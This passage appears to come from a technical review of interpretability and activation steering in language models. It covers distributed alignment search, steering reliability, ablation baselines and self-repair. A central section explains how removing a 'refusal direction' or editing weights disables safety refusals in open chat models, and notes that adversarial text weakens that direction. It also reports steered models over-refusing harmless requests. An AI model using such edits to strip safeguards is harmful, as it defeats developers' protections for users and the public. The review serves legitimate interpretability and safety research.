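With two dimensions and one swapped coordinate, the method only has to learn an angle. If it learns the direction (0.6, 0.8), it makes the same swap as in the table. Researchers then score the subspace by its interchange intervention accuracy, where 1 is a perfect score. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that this accuracy measures how closely the model's outputs after swaps match those of the proposed algorithm.

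The original method requires researchers to try different subspace sizes by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each rotated coordinate, so training also determines how many coordinates to swap.

Geiger and colleagues found subspaces that matched their hypotheses perfectly in two experiments. In one, the variable was whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "animal". But they could break its subspace into smaller parts that represented the identities of the words. The perfect match therefore didn't show that the network stored the relation as a single unit.

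Tigges and colleagues compared directions learned in different ways on Pythia-1.4b. They fitted each one to simple artificial reviews, then swapped the component between reviews with opposite sentiment. The table gives the percentage of answers that reversed, using the best layer for each method:

| Direction or subspace | Artificial reviews, new adjectives | Real reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search, one dimension | 100.0 | 53.5 |
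| Distributed alignment search, three dimensions | 95.5 | 39.4 |
| Linear probe | 86.4 | 16.8 |
| Difference-in-means | 81.8 | 17.4 |
| Random direction | 0.0 | 0.6 |

Distributed alignment search did best, as we might expect, because the researchers trained it on the effect of the swap. The three-dimensional version had more freedom to fit the artificial reviews but generalised less well to real ones, which suggests overfitting.

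### Controls for an edit

A large effect may only mean that the edit damaged the model. The usual check is to repeat the edit with random directions of the same length. When Tigges and colleagues removed random directions from Pythia-2.8b, accuracy changed by less than 1 per cent. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) similarly reports that removing a sentiment direction from Qwen3-8B, a newer model, reduced classification accuracy by 37.2 percentage points, while removing random directions reduced it by at most 0.88 points in any of the three models tested.

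A random vector of the same length is a good control for addition, because it moves the activation as far as the real vector does. A random direction is a weaker control for directional ablation, because the size of that edit depends on how much of the activation lies along the direction. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, the component along a random direction is typically about 1/64 of the activation's length, so removing it changes very little. A stricter control would move the activation as far as the real edit does, or remove a direction computed for an unrelated concept.

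Researchers also need to test the model on unrelated tasks, since an edit that makes reviews more negative may also make the model worse at arithmetic. Braun reports that in earlier work with difference-in-means vectors, moderate edits lowered scores on a broad test of knowledge by a couple of percentage points, and strong edits made the text noticeably worse.

Testing on held-out prompts shows whether the direction represents more than the wording of the examples used to find it. Tigges and colleagues tested their directions on adjectives they had not used for fitting, and then on real reviews. If they had tested only on artificial examples, they would have missed the drop from 100 to 53.5 per cent in the table.

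Edits need to be tested at a range of strengths because a weak edit may do nothing and a strong one may break the model. Tan and colleagues multiplied each vector by seven values from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the resulting logit differences. They call the slope of this line steerability. It should be positive if adding the vector makes the behaviour more likely and subtracting the vector makes it less likely.

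Researchers who choose the best edit strength on one set of prompts must measure its effect on other prompts. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the best on half of their instructions, and reported its score on the other half. For every method, stronger edits made the model worse at following instructions. In earlier layers, edits that were too strong also made the concept less evident.

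### How reliably steering works

The average effect of editing along a direction can be reproduced. *MURANO* (2026) repeated an earlier experiment that used difference-in-means to find a truth direction in LLaMA-2-13B. Adding the direction to the representations of false statements closed 88% of the gap between the model's average scores for true and false statements, compared with 85% in the original study. Subtracting it from those of true statements closed 98%, compared with 97%.

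A steering vector can have a positive average effect and still fail on many prompts. If it raises the logit difference by 2 on 55 per cent of prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other 45 per cent, the average effect is 0.65. Tan and colleagues steered Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat with difference-in-means vectors on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as sycophancy and preferring immediate rewards. For several datasets, the vector pushed the model in the wrong direction on almost half of the prompts.

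Some of this variation came from the format of the questions. The researchers had made "A" the desired answer as often as "B" when they computed the vectors, which should have cancelled out the effect of the letters. But the models were still often easier to steer towards one letter than the other, and the favoured letter differed between datasets.

The researchers then added instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Datasets where steering worked well with the original prompts were usually also those where it worked well with the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, but the effects were smaller on average. Vectors also tended to transfer less well when the unsteered model behaved differently under the two kinds of prompt, although this relationship was weak. Poorer transfer in these cases could still be a problem in practice,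 because people often want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

Steerability was similar in the two models, with a rank correlation of 0.77 across datasets, so it seems to depend more on the behaviour than on the model. Braun found that steering Llama 2-7B-Chat worked better when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions. Suppose half of the pairs differ by (3, 4) and the other half by (3, −4). The average difference is (3, 0), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.6 with each. Adding it changes only the first coordinate, although every pair differs in both.

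Steering also worked better when the two sets of activations overlapped less along the vector. Researchers can check both measures before steering, because both use only the activations used to compute the vector. Braun also computed vectors from seven kinds of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and mostly on the same datasets.

Wu and colleagues compared steering with other ways of controlling a model's longer, open-ended answers. An LLM judge gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent text. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. The table averages results over Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a text that contains the concept above one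 that doesn't, so 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Detection, out of 1 | Steering, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation from a few directions, called features, out of a large set. ReFT-r1 also edits along a single direction but scored more than twice as high as difference-in-means, so the low scores of the simpler methods don't show that steering needs more than one direction. Asking the model to include the concept still worked better than any edit to its activations.

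The result for sparse autoencoders depends partly on how researchers choose the features. The benchmark used features labeled by a language model. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) instead chose features that were active on Stack Exchange posts with a particular tag, such as "baseball". On Gemma-2-9B, steering with these features came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA but fell short of prompting. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels than with the old ones, so some of the improvement may come from easier concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that the judge gave a concept score of 0 to several texts that clearly matched the intended topic, which makes the scores less certain.

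## What the refusal-direction experiments found

Refusal suits representation editing because researchers can recognise it easily and developers train it into chat models on purpose. Arditi and colleagues concluded that a single direction in each model is necessary and sufficient for refusal. Later studies reproduced the effects of this kind of edit, but they also found other directions that control refusal, and evidence that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal.

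### One direction in each of 13 models

The experiment covered 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families. For each model, the researchers computed many candidate directions by applying difference-in-means to 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and kept the one that worked best on a separate set of prompts.

The researchers then tested that direction on 100 new harmful instructions and 100 new harmless ones. Removing it from the activations made the models refuse far fewer of the harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, for example, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide them because yoga can be dangerous.

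The researchers scored each answer in two ways. They searched it for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry", and they used a separate model to check whether it contained harmful content. The two scores can differ. For example, one edited model was asked to prove that the Earth is flat and explained that it is round. This answer contains neither a refusal phrase nor harmful content, so counting phrases alone would have exaggerated the effect of the edit. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* later compared phrase matching and a trained classifier with human labels on 401 answers. Phrase matching matched the human labels on 90.0 per cent of the answers, and the classifier did so on 96.3 per cent.

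Arditi and colleagues also showed that permanently changing a model's weights can have the same effect as removing the direction during a run. In one small model, they found that a piece of adversarial text that prevents refusal also weakens the direction in the model's activations.

### Side effects

The researchers ran five tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics on each model before and after the edit, to check whether removing the direction damaged other abilities. In 11 of the 13 models, every score stayed within the 99 per cent confidence interval of the original. The exceptions were Qwen 7B and Yi 34B. Qwen 7B fell from 48.1 to 41.8 on a set of mathematics problems and by 2 points on a broad test of knowledge, and Yi 34B lost 1.4 and 1.3 points on two tests.

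A model could have lost a little accuracy even if its score falls inside the interval. One of the tests has only 400 questions. For a model that answers 80 per cent of them correctly, a 99 per cent interval extends about 5 points on either side, so the researchers could easily have missed a drop of 3 points.

After the edit, all 13 models scored lower on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The drops ranged from 1.0 to 5.9 points. If each model had been as likely to gain as to lose, the chance of 13 losses would be about 1 in 8,000. TruthfulQA includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, where a good answer often rejects the premise. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, Llama-3 8B normally replied that there was no conclusive evidence that they are, but after the edit it suggested reasons for a cover-up.

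This could mean that models use the same direction to refuse requests and to challenge false premises. Another possibility is that difference-in-means finds a direction that mixes refusal with something else. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, provide some evidence for the second explanation. They used gradient descent to search for directions that control refusal but change the answers to harmless prompts as little as possible. The table shows TruthfulQA scores before and after removing each kind of direction:

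| Model | No edit | Difference-in-means removed | Optimised direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 42.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 |

The optimised directions reduced the loss by 40 per cent on average, so part of the loss came from the choice of direction. Some loss remained in every model, as we would expect if refusing and challenging a premise also overlap.

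### "Necessary", "sufficient" and "single"

Arditi and colleagues call the direction necessary because removing it disables refusal, and sufficient because adding it causes refusal. Their Llama-2 results are an exception to the first claim. Llama-2 models come with default instructions to avoid harmful content. When the prompt included these instructions, the edited Llama-2 models were much less likely to comply with harmful requests, even though the edit prevents a model from representing the direction. These models must therefore have some other way of refusing. The same instructions made little difference to edited Qwen models.

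The word "single" is harder to support, because the method returns one direction per model even if others would also work. Testing the chosen direction on new prompts can't show that it is unique.

Suppose an activation has two entries, a and b, and a model refuses when a + b is more than 5. Harmful prompts give (4, 4) and harmless ones give (0, 0), so difference-in-means finds the direction of (4, 4). Removing this direction turns (4, 4) into (0, 0), and the model stops refusing. Adding (4, 4) to a harmless prompt's activation makes the model refuse. The direction of a alone also passes both tests. Removing it turns (4, 4) into (0, 4), which sums to 4, and adding (6, 0) to a harmless prompt's activation gives a sum of 6. The direction of b alone passes for the same reasons, although it is perpendicular to the direction of a.

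Arditi and colleagues present their paper as an existence proof and leave open what the direction means. They also think every measure they used to check whether a model remains coherent is flawed in some way.

### Cones of directions

Wollschläger and colleagues looked for regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal. They started with several perpendicular directions and considered every weighted sum of them with no negative weights. These sums form a cone. In the toy model, a and b define a two-dimensional cone, and every direction in it passes both tests if the added vector has a length of 6.

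The researchers trained cones of different sizes and sampled 256 directions from each to check that they worked. They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As they added dimensions, more of the sampled directions had only a weak effect. This happened at fewer dimensions in smaller Qwen models than in larger ones, possibly because a larger model's residual stream has more room for separate directions.

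These cones show that more than one direction works, but not that a model has several mechanisms for refusing. The toy model has a cone of directions even though it has only one sum and one threshold.

To look for separate mechanisms, Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether the directions affect each other. Even perpendicular directions can affect each other, because later layers may compute one from the other. When they removed one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other became weaker in later layers. They then searched for pairs that are "representationally independent", meaning that removing either direction doesn't change the other's cosine similarity with the activations at any layer. They found several such directions in each model, and removing any of them reduced refusal more than removing random vectors did. The effect became smaller as they searched for more directions.

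In Gemma 2 2B, removing several independent directions together reduced refusal more than removing one, but removing several difference-in-means directions together did not. These results show that several separate signals contribute to refusal, whether or not a later part of the model combines them. Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that multiple independent mechanisms drive refusal, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The toy model has only one mechanism, yet removing a leaves b at 4, and removing both lowers the sum from 4 to 0. The researchers also point out that they optimised every direction towards the same target answers, which may have limited how different the directions could be.

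### Harmfulness and refusal

Arditi and colleagues compared harmful instructions, which the models refused, with harmless ones, which the models answered. A direction computed from this comparison could therefore represent harmfulness, refusal or a mixture of the two. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated them by studying harmless prompts that models refused and harmful prompts that they answered. Llama 3, for example, refused to answer "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", a harmless question about a trading strategy.

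One study examined activations at two points in the prompt in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. When a model refused a harmless question, its activations resembled those for other harmless questions at the earlier point, but those for refused harmful requests at the later point. When a model accepted a harmful request, its activations resembled those for other harmful requests at the earlier point, but those for accepted harmless requests at the later point. The activations thus carried information about whether a request was harmful even when the model refused a harmless request or accepted a harmful one.

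Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the earlier point and a refusal direction from the later one. In Llama 2, the average cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. At the most effective settings, Llama 3 refused 94 per cent of these requests with the harmfulness direction and 100 per cent with the refusal direction. In the other two models, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction. They suggest that a signal of harmfulness isn't always enough to make a model refuse.

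Since both directions can cause refusal, the researchers needed a task in which they would have different effects. After each request, they asked the model whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. If the model now treats a harmless request as harmful, its answer should change from "No" to "Certainly", which sounds like agreement rather than refusal. The table shows the results for Qwen2, and the other models behaved similarly:

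| Request | Answer without an edit | Edit | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Add harmfulness direction | Shifts to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | No | Add refusal direction | Mostly stays "No" |
| Harmful | Certainly | Subtract harmfulness direction | Shifts to "No" |
| Harmful | Certainly | Subtract refusal direction | Stays "Certainly" |

The results for the harmfulness direction are more convincing than those for the refusal direction. Adding the harmfulness direction makes a model refuse an ordinary request but answer "Certainly" to the question about harm. A direction that only made negative replies more likely could not do both. The refusal direction left the answers unchanged, but it could have made a request seem more harmful and also made "No" more likely, so that the two effects cancelled out. However, subtracting it from harmless requests tended to produce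 "Certainly", which suggests that the direction affects the reply itself rather than the judgement of harm.

Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their direction might represent harm. Zhao and colleagues' results make this less likely, but they don't settle the question for all 13 models, because the two teams computed the refusal direction slightly differently. Zhao and colleagues also call their paper an existence proof and note that it covers only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

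The harmfulness and refusal directions also differed in how much they varied across categories of harm. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories. The corresponding figure for the refusal directions was 0.89. The model therefore appeared to represent refusal more uniformly across categories than harmfulness.

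### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm, such as when a request is incomplete, asks a text model for something it can't produce, or assumes the model has a body. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* covers 11 categories, including these, several kinds of unsafe request, and harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. It computes a direction for each category in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B, using 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 that do not.

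In Gemma, directions computed from different prompts in the same category had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97, so chance differences between samples were small. Between categories, the similarity ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. The four categories from one collection of unsafe requests had similarities of 0.73 to 0.92 with each other, which is broadly consistent with Zhao and colleagues' findings. The lowest values were between safety-related refusals and the other kinds.

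The paper then added each direction to Gemma's activations while the model responded to 200 prompts, 100 of which called for refusal. In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of those 100 prompts that Gemma refused, and the second is the percentage of the other 100 that it wrongly refused.

| Category used to compute the direction | Strength 10 | Strength 30 | Strength 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
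| Hate speech | 94, 22 | 98, 65 | 100, 100 |
| Incomplete requests | 94, 20 | 92, 38 | 94, 47 |
| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 96, 24 | 95, 65 | 100, 96 |

The last two directions are almost perpendicular, but strengthening either of them mainly increased wrongful refusals. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* describes this as a single control knob, although the direction for incomplete requests needed a higher strength to have a similar effect. At strength 100, nearly every direction made Gemma refuse almost everything, so comparisons at that strength are not very informative. Qwen was an exception when steered along the direction for incomplete requests, refusing only about half of each set of prompts.

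The directions had clearer effects on the reasons the models gave for refusing. In a test with 25 prompts per direction, Gemma always cited its own limitations when steered along the direction for requests that treat it as human. With the direction for incomplete requests, it said the request was unclear in 76 per cent of its refusals. The pattern was less consistent in the other models, which mostly gave safety reasons even with the direction for requests that treat them as human.

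Removing a direction gave different results from adding it. Removing most directions computed from one category did little to reduce refusal across a mixture of categories, although a few had large effects in Qwen. Removing directions computed from several categories usually reduced it more, but the effect varied considerably with the choice of prompts. So in these experiments, a direction could be sufficient to cause refusal without being necessary for it.

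A shared component could explain both results. Suppose a model refuses when the first entry of an activation is above 3, and the other two entries determine the wording. Unsafe requests give (5, 10, 0), incomplete requests give (5, 0, 10) and ordinary requests give (0, 0, 0). The two refusal directions have a cosine similarity of only 0.2, but adding either vector to an ordinary request raises the first entry to 5 and causes refusal. Removing the unsafe-request direction from an incomplete request leaves (4, −2, 10), so the model still refuses. The average of the two directions points along (1, 1, 1), and removing it reduces the first entry to 0 for both kinds of request.

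The paper used sparse autoencoders to look for such a shared component. For each category, it ranked 16,384 features by how much more often they were active on refused prompts than on answered ones. Any two categories shared between 731 and 977 of their top 1,000 features, compared with about 61 for two random lists. Some of this overlap may arise because most categories used the same pool of harmless prompts for comparison.

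The shared component did not account for every refusal. After the researchers removed one safety-related direction from Gemma, the model refused few of the unsafe requests but still refused 34 to 45 per cent of requests in the four categories unrelated to safety. It had refused all of these requests before the edit.

### Which parts of the 2024 claim survive

Wollschläger and colleagues replicated the original study's main experimental result in newer models. Removing a difference-in-means direction reduced refusal, and adding it caused refusal. However, adding any one of many other directions can also make a model refuse.

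The claim that the direction is necessary needs more qualification. Many models depend strongly on it to refuse harmful requests, but Llama-2 could still decline when its instructions told it to, and Gemma could still refuse for reasons unrelated to safety. The direction is "single" in the sense that changing it alone is often enough to control refusal, though other things in the model also contribute.

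The three later papers tested models with at most 14 billion parameters, while Arditi and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion. If larger models have room for more separate refusal directions, as the Qwen results suggest, the original claim may understate the complexity of refusal even more in those models.

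## When an intervention disturbs more than its target

The refusal experiments, like all interventions, show how a model behaves in an altered state. Researchers use them to infer what happens in ordinary runs, and that inference can fail even if every measurement is correct. The altered activation may be off-distribution and cause later layers to respond in unusual ways. Later components may also compensate for the change, making an important component look unimportant.

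### How interventions leave the ordinary range

As with directional ablation, zero isn't necessarily neutral. If a neuron outputs 6 when a statement is true and 2 when it is false, setting it to zero moves it beyond its value for a false statement. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measure this with a dose, λ. If a is the neuron's value on a statement, a′ its value on a matched statement with the opposite truth value, and v the replacement, then

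λ = (2v − a − a′) / (a − a′).

The dose is 1 if the neuron keeps its value, −1 if it is set to its value for the opposite statement, and 0 if it is set to the midpoint between the two. Zeroing the neuron in the example gives (0 − 6 − 2) / (6 − 2) = −2. Zeroing gives a different dose on each pair of statements, so a researcher who uses it doesn't control how far the intervention goes.

Averaging can also produce states the model doesn't normally produce. If a head writes (3, 0) for one name and (0, 3) for another, its average output is (1.5, 1.5), which it writes for neither name. Strong steering can push activations much further from their usual values. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) mentions experiments that multiply a feature's value by up to 15.

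Combining parts of activations from two runs can produce an unusual activation even when each part is ordinary. Suppose the activations for some class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates will eventually produce an activation outside the ordinary region unless that region is a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes. Patching a whole vector avoids this problem within the vector, but the model may never have computed that vector alongside the run's other activations.

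To detect such states, Grant and colleagues compared edited activations with ordinary ones. They plotted both along the two directions in which the activations varied most, then calculated the earth mover's distance, the least movement needed to turn one cloud of points into the other. As a baseline, they compared ordinary activations with each other. Edits with difference-in-means, sparse autoencoders and a version of distributed alignment search all produced distances above this baseline. The attention patterns that Zhang and Nanda found under Gaussian noise are a less direct sign of the same problem.

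### Harmless and harmful divergence

An unfamiliar activation is harmless if later computation does not depend on what is unusual about it. For example, if later layers use only the sign of a number, replacing 7 with 2 does not change the model's answer, even if 2 never occurs alongside the rest of the activation. Grant and colleagues stress that whether a replacement is harmless depends on the claim being tested. Replacing 7 with 2 may undermine a claim about an individual weight applied to the number, even if it is harmless for a claim about the model's answer.

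Divergence is harmful when it activates a route that ordinary inputs don't use. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with three hidden units that read an activation of four numbers, h:

unit 1 = 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5

unit 2 = h₂ − 0.5

unit 3 = h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

Each unit outputs 0 if its result is negative. The network answers A if the outputs add up to more than 0, and B otherwise. Two ordinary activations lead to each answer, and the difference between their averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this vector to the B activations gives:

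| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A, (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A, (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First B, (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second B, (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B edited, (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B edited, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits change the answer to A, but the first works entirely through unit 3, which is inactive on every ordinary input. A researcher who looked only at the answers would count both edits as successes.

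Grant and colleagues suggest moving the edited activation to the nearest mixture of ordinary A activations and seeing whether the effect survives. Here, both edited activations move to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two A activations, where the sum is 0 and the effect disappears. The check is too strict, because the second edit also fails it even though that edit works through unit 1, as the first A activation does. Their other suggestion, checking which units become active, distinguishes the two edits.

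An edit can also do damage that appears only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues added a third answer, C, and a number representing the context. With ordinary activations, the network never answers C when this number is below 1. After the first edit, it answers C whenever the number is above 0.75, so tests at 0.5 would not reveal the change.

The proposed remedy is to add a penalty, the counterfactual latent loss, when training distributed alignment search. It penalises swapped activations for differing from the average of ordinary activations that already have the values the swap should produce. For a swap that should produce a positive review in French, the target is the average over real positive reviews in French. On a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced divergence without making the swaps less accurate. In a synthetic task with ten classes, training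 on a modified penalty alone gave an earth mover's distance of 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary training. Accuracy was above 99 per cent with both, and the penalty also helped the learned directions transfer to classes outside the training set.

The penalty reduces all divergence, whether harmful or harmless, and Grant and colleagues warn that a small divergence can still activate a hidden route. The penalty's targets are also averages, and the example of (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) shows that a network may not treat the average of several A activations as an A.

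### Choosing a baseline

To ablate, or disable, a component, researchers must choose a baseline to put in its place. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways a baseline can make the model worse. Deletion removes information that the model needed. Spoofing inserts information that is misleading or conflicts with the rest of the run. Only the harm from deletion reflects the component's importance.

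Suppose a component outputs 3 on half of the prompts and 5 on the other half, and the loss is the square of the error in this value. Replacing the value with zero gives an average loss of (9 + 25)/2 = 17. Replacing it with the value from a random prompt gives an average loss of 2, because the replacement is right half the time and wrong by 2 otherwise. Replacing it with the average, 4, gives a loss of 1, because the replacement is always wrong by 1. No constant gives a lower average loss, so when the value is replaced with zero, deletion accounts for 1 of the 17 and spoofing for the other 16.

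Li and Janson's method, optimal ablation, uses gradient descent to find the constant that does the least damage across a set of prompts. They compared it with other baselines on the indirect-object task, for every attention head and MLP in GPT-2 small. For the median component, the table gives the damage from optimal ablation as a percentage of each baseline's damage. The last column shows how closely each baseline's ranking of components agrees with the ranking from matched prompts with different names.

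| Baseline | Optimal damage as a share of this baseline's | Rank correlation with matched prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Random prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Average | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

By this measure, spoofing caused about 89 per cent of the damage from zeroing the median component. Optimal ablation did 88.9 per cent as much damage as using matched prompts, a much smaller gap than with zeroing. This supports Zhang and Nanda's preference for swapping similar tokens, although optimal ablation also works on tasks for which researchers can't construct a matched prompt.

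The choice also affects causal tracing. When Li and Janson corrupted the subject of a factual prompt with an optimal constant instead of noise, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 of GPT-2 XL at the last token recovered 42.6 per cent of the lost probability. With noise, restoring any five attention layers at that token recovered at most 20.2 per cent.

An optimal constant can still spoof later layers, because every available value may convey something to them and the method doesn't restrict the constant to the component's ordinary range. The constant can also supply any information that is the same on every prompt in the task. If a component only signals that the answer is a name, the constant can carry the same signal, and the component will seem to do nothing.

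An investigator can repeat an ablation with several baselines. If a component matters only when zeroed, spoofing is a likely explanation. The case for its importance is stronger if it also matters when its activation is replaced with one from a matched prompt and with an optimal constant. As with representation editing, tests on unrelated tasks can reveal side effects.

### Direct and total effects

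Even with a good baseline, an ablation can mislead if later components compensate. The direct effect of a change is how much the output would change if every other component kept its original output. The total effect also includes how later components respond. In this example, a researcher removes a head that contributes 4 to the logit difference:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The head | 4 | 0 |
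| A backup head | 0.5 | 2 |
| An MLP that opposes the answer | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Everything else | 2 | 2 |
| Sum, with the original divisor | 5 | 3.5 |
| Actual logit difference | 5 | 4 |

The last two rows differ because removing the head reduces the norm of the residual stream, so the final layer normalisation divides by a smaller number. The new divisor is 0.875 times the old one, so 3.5 becomes 3.5/0.875 = 4. The direct effect is −4, but the total effect is only −1. The difference of 3 is called self-repair. The backup head accounts for 1.5 of it, the MLP for 1 and the normalisation for 0.5.

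An attention head's direct effect is what it adds to the answer in an ordinary run, and its total effect is how much worse the model does without it. An early head, such as the previous-token head in induction, may have almost no direct effect but a large total effect.

### How much models compensate

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured both effects in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts and recorded how the direct contributions of later layers changed. In one example, attention layer 20 contributed substantially more when they replaced the output of attention layer 18. For the middle layers, compensation restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Some of this compensation came from late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token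 but lowered it less after the replacement.

Replacing a whole layer is a large disturbance, so *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) ablated single heads instead, using ordinary text and models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens the model overcompensated, and its prediction improved.

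More recent work suggests that the amount restored also depends on the size of the model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja et al., 2026) compared six Pythia models on the indirect-object task and estimated how much each restores when the removed heads directly contribute 0.5 to the logit difference. The 410-million-parameter model restored about 0.55, slightly more than it had lost, while the 12-billion-parameter model restored only about 0.12.

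Backup heads still offset part of the loss in the larger, 12-billion-parameter model. In a related test with a direct loss of about 0.85, the model's logit difference fell by 0.58, compared with 0.88 when Gupta and colleagues held the backup heads at their original outputs.

Their results cover one task, and the Chinchilla model compensated strongly on another, so larger models may not compensate less in general. Gupta and colleagues also found self-repair in Llama 3.1 8B, but all the models they tested are older and much smaller than the leading models of 2026.

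### Possible causes

Wang and colleagues, who discovered the backup name movers, suspected that they were caused by dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. But dropout cannot be the only cause, because the Chinchilla model also has backups and its developers did not use dropout. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break a component, which would make backups useful.

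Some self-repair is a side effect of layer normalisation, as in the example. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offset about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as a rough guide. For one head in Pythia-160M, setting the output to zero reduced the divisor on every token they examined, while replacing it with values from random text reduced the divisor on 91 per cent of them. They therefore recommend either holding the divisor fixed or avoiding zero ablation.

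Some neurons also cancel part of what earlier components write, and they cancel less when those components write less. In the last MLP of Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in more than 40 per cent of cases. In Pythia-160M, the neurons responsible changed from prompt to prompt, so a researcher can't find them once and disable them in every experiment.

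These neurons fit Ahmad and colleagues' broader explanation that self-repair comes from relationships already present in the ordinary run. The researchers changed the dose, λ, to neurons that help a model judge whether statements are true, then measured the contribution of later units. Suppose a unit's contribution is 1 − 2λ. It contributes −1 in the ordinary run (λ = 1), 1 when λ = 0 and 3 when λ = −1. This increase can look like a response to the damage, but the contribution follows the same linear relationship throughout.

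The experiment covered chat models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Of 81 later units, 52 had a reliably negative slope like this one and 16 had a positive slope. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two intermediate doses fairly well. Within the tested range, this is evidence against backups that switch on only when the signal falls below some threshold. However, Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose weights favour or suppress words about truth and falsehood, and tested only one task in these models, so the result may not explain self-repair elsewhere. Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5 per cent of the response they checked. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's estimate, because moving a neuron towards its value for the opposite statement doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream.

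Layers also counteract each other without any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, the vector each layer adds tends to point partly against the one the previous layer added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The correction grew when they amplified the previous layer's output. They suggest that this helps explain why steering often needs very large vectors. This pattern can't fully explain self-repair, because GPT-2 lacks it but still compensates for missing heads.

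### Finding the components that compensate

Investigators who report both direct and total effects can see when compensation may be hiding a component's role. To find the source of the compensation, they can repeat the ablation while holding groups of later components at their original outputs, as Gupta and colleagues did. Rushing and Nanda point out that self-repair is usually incomplete, so circuit searches should still find the most important components but may misclassify borderline ones.

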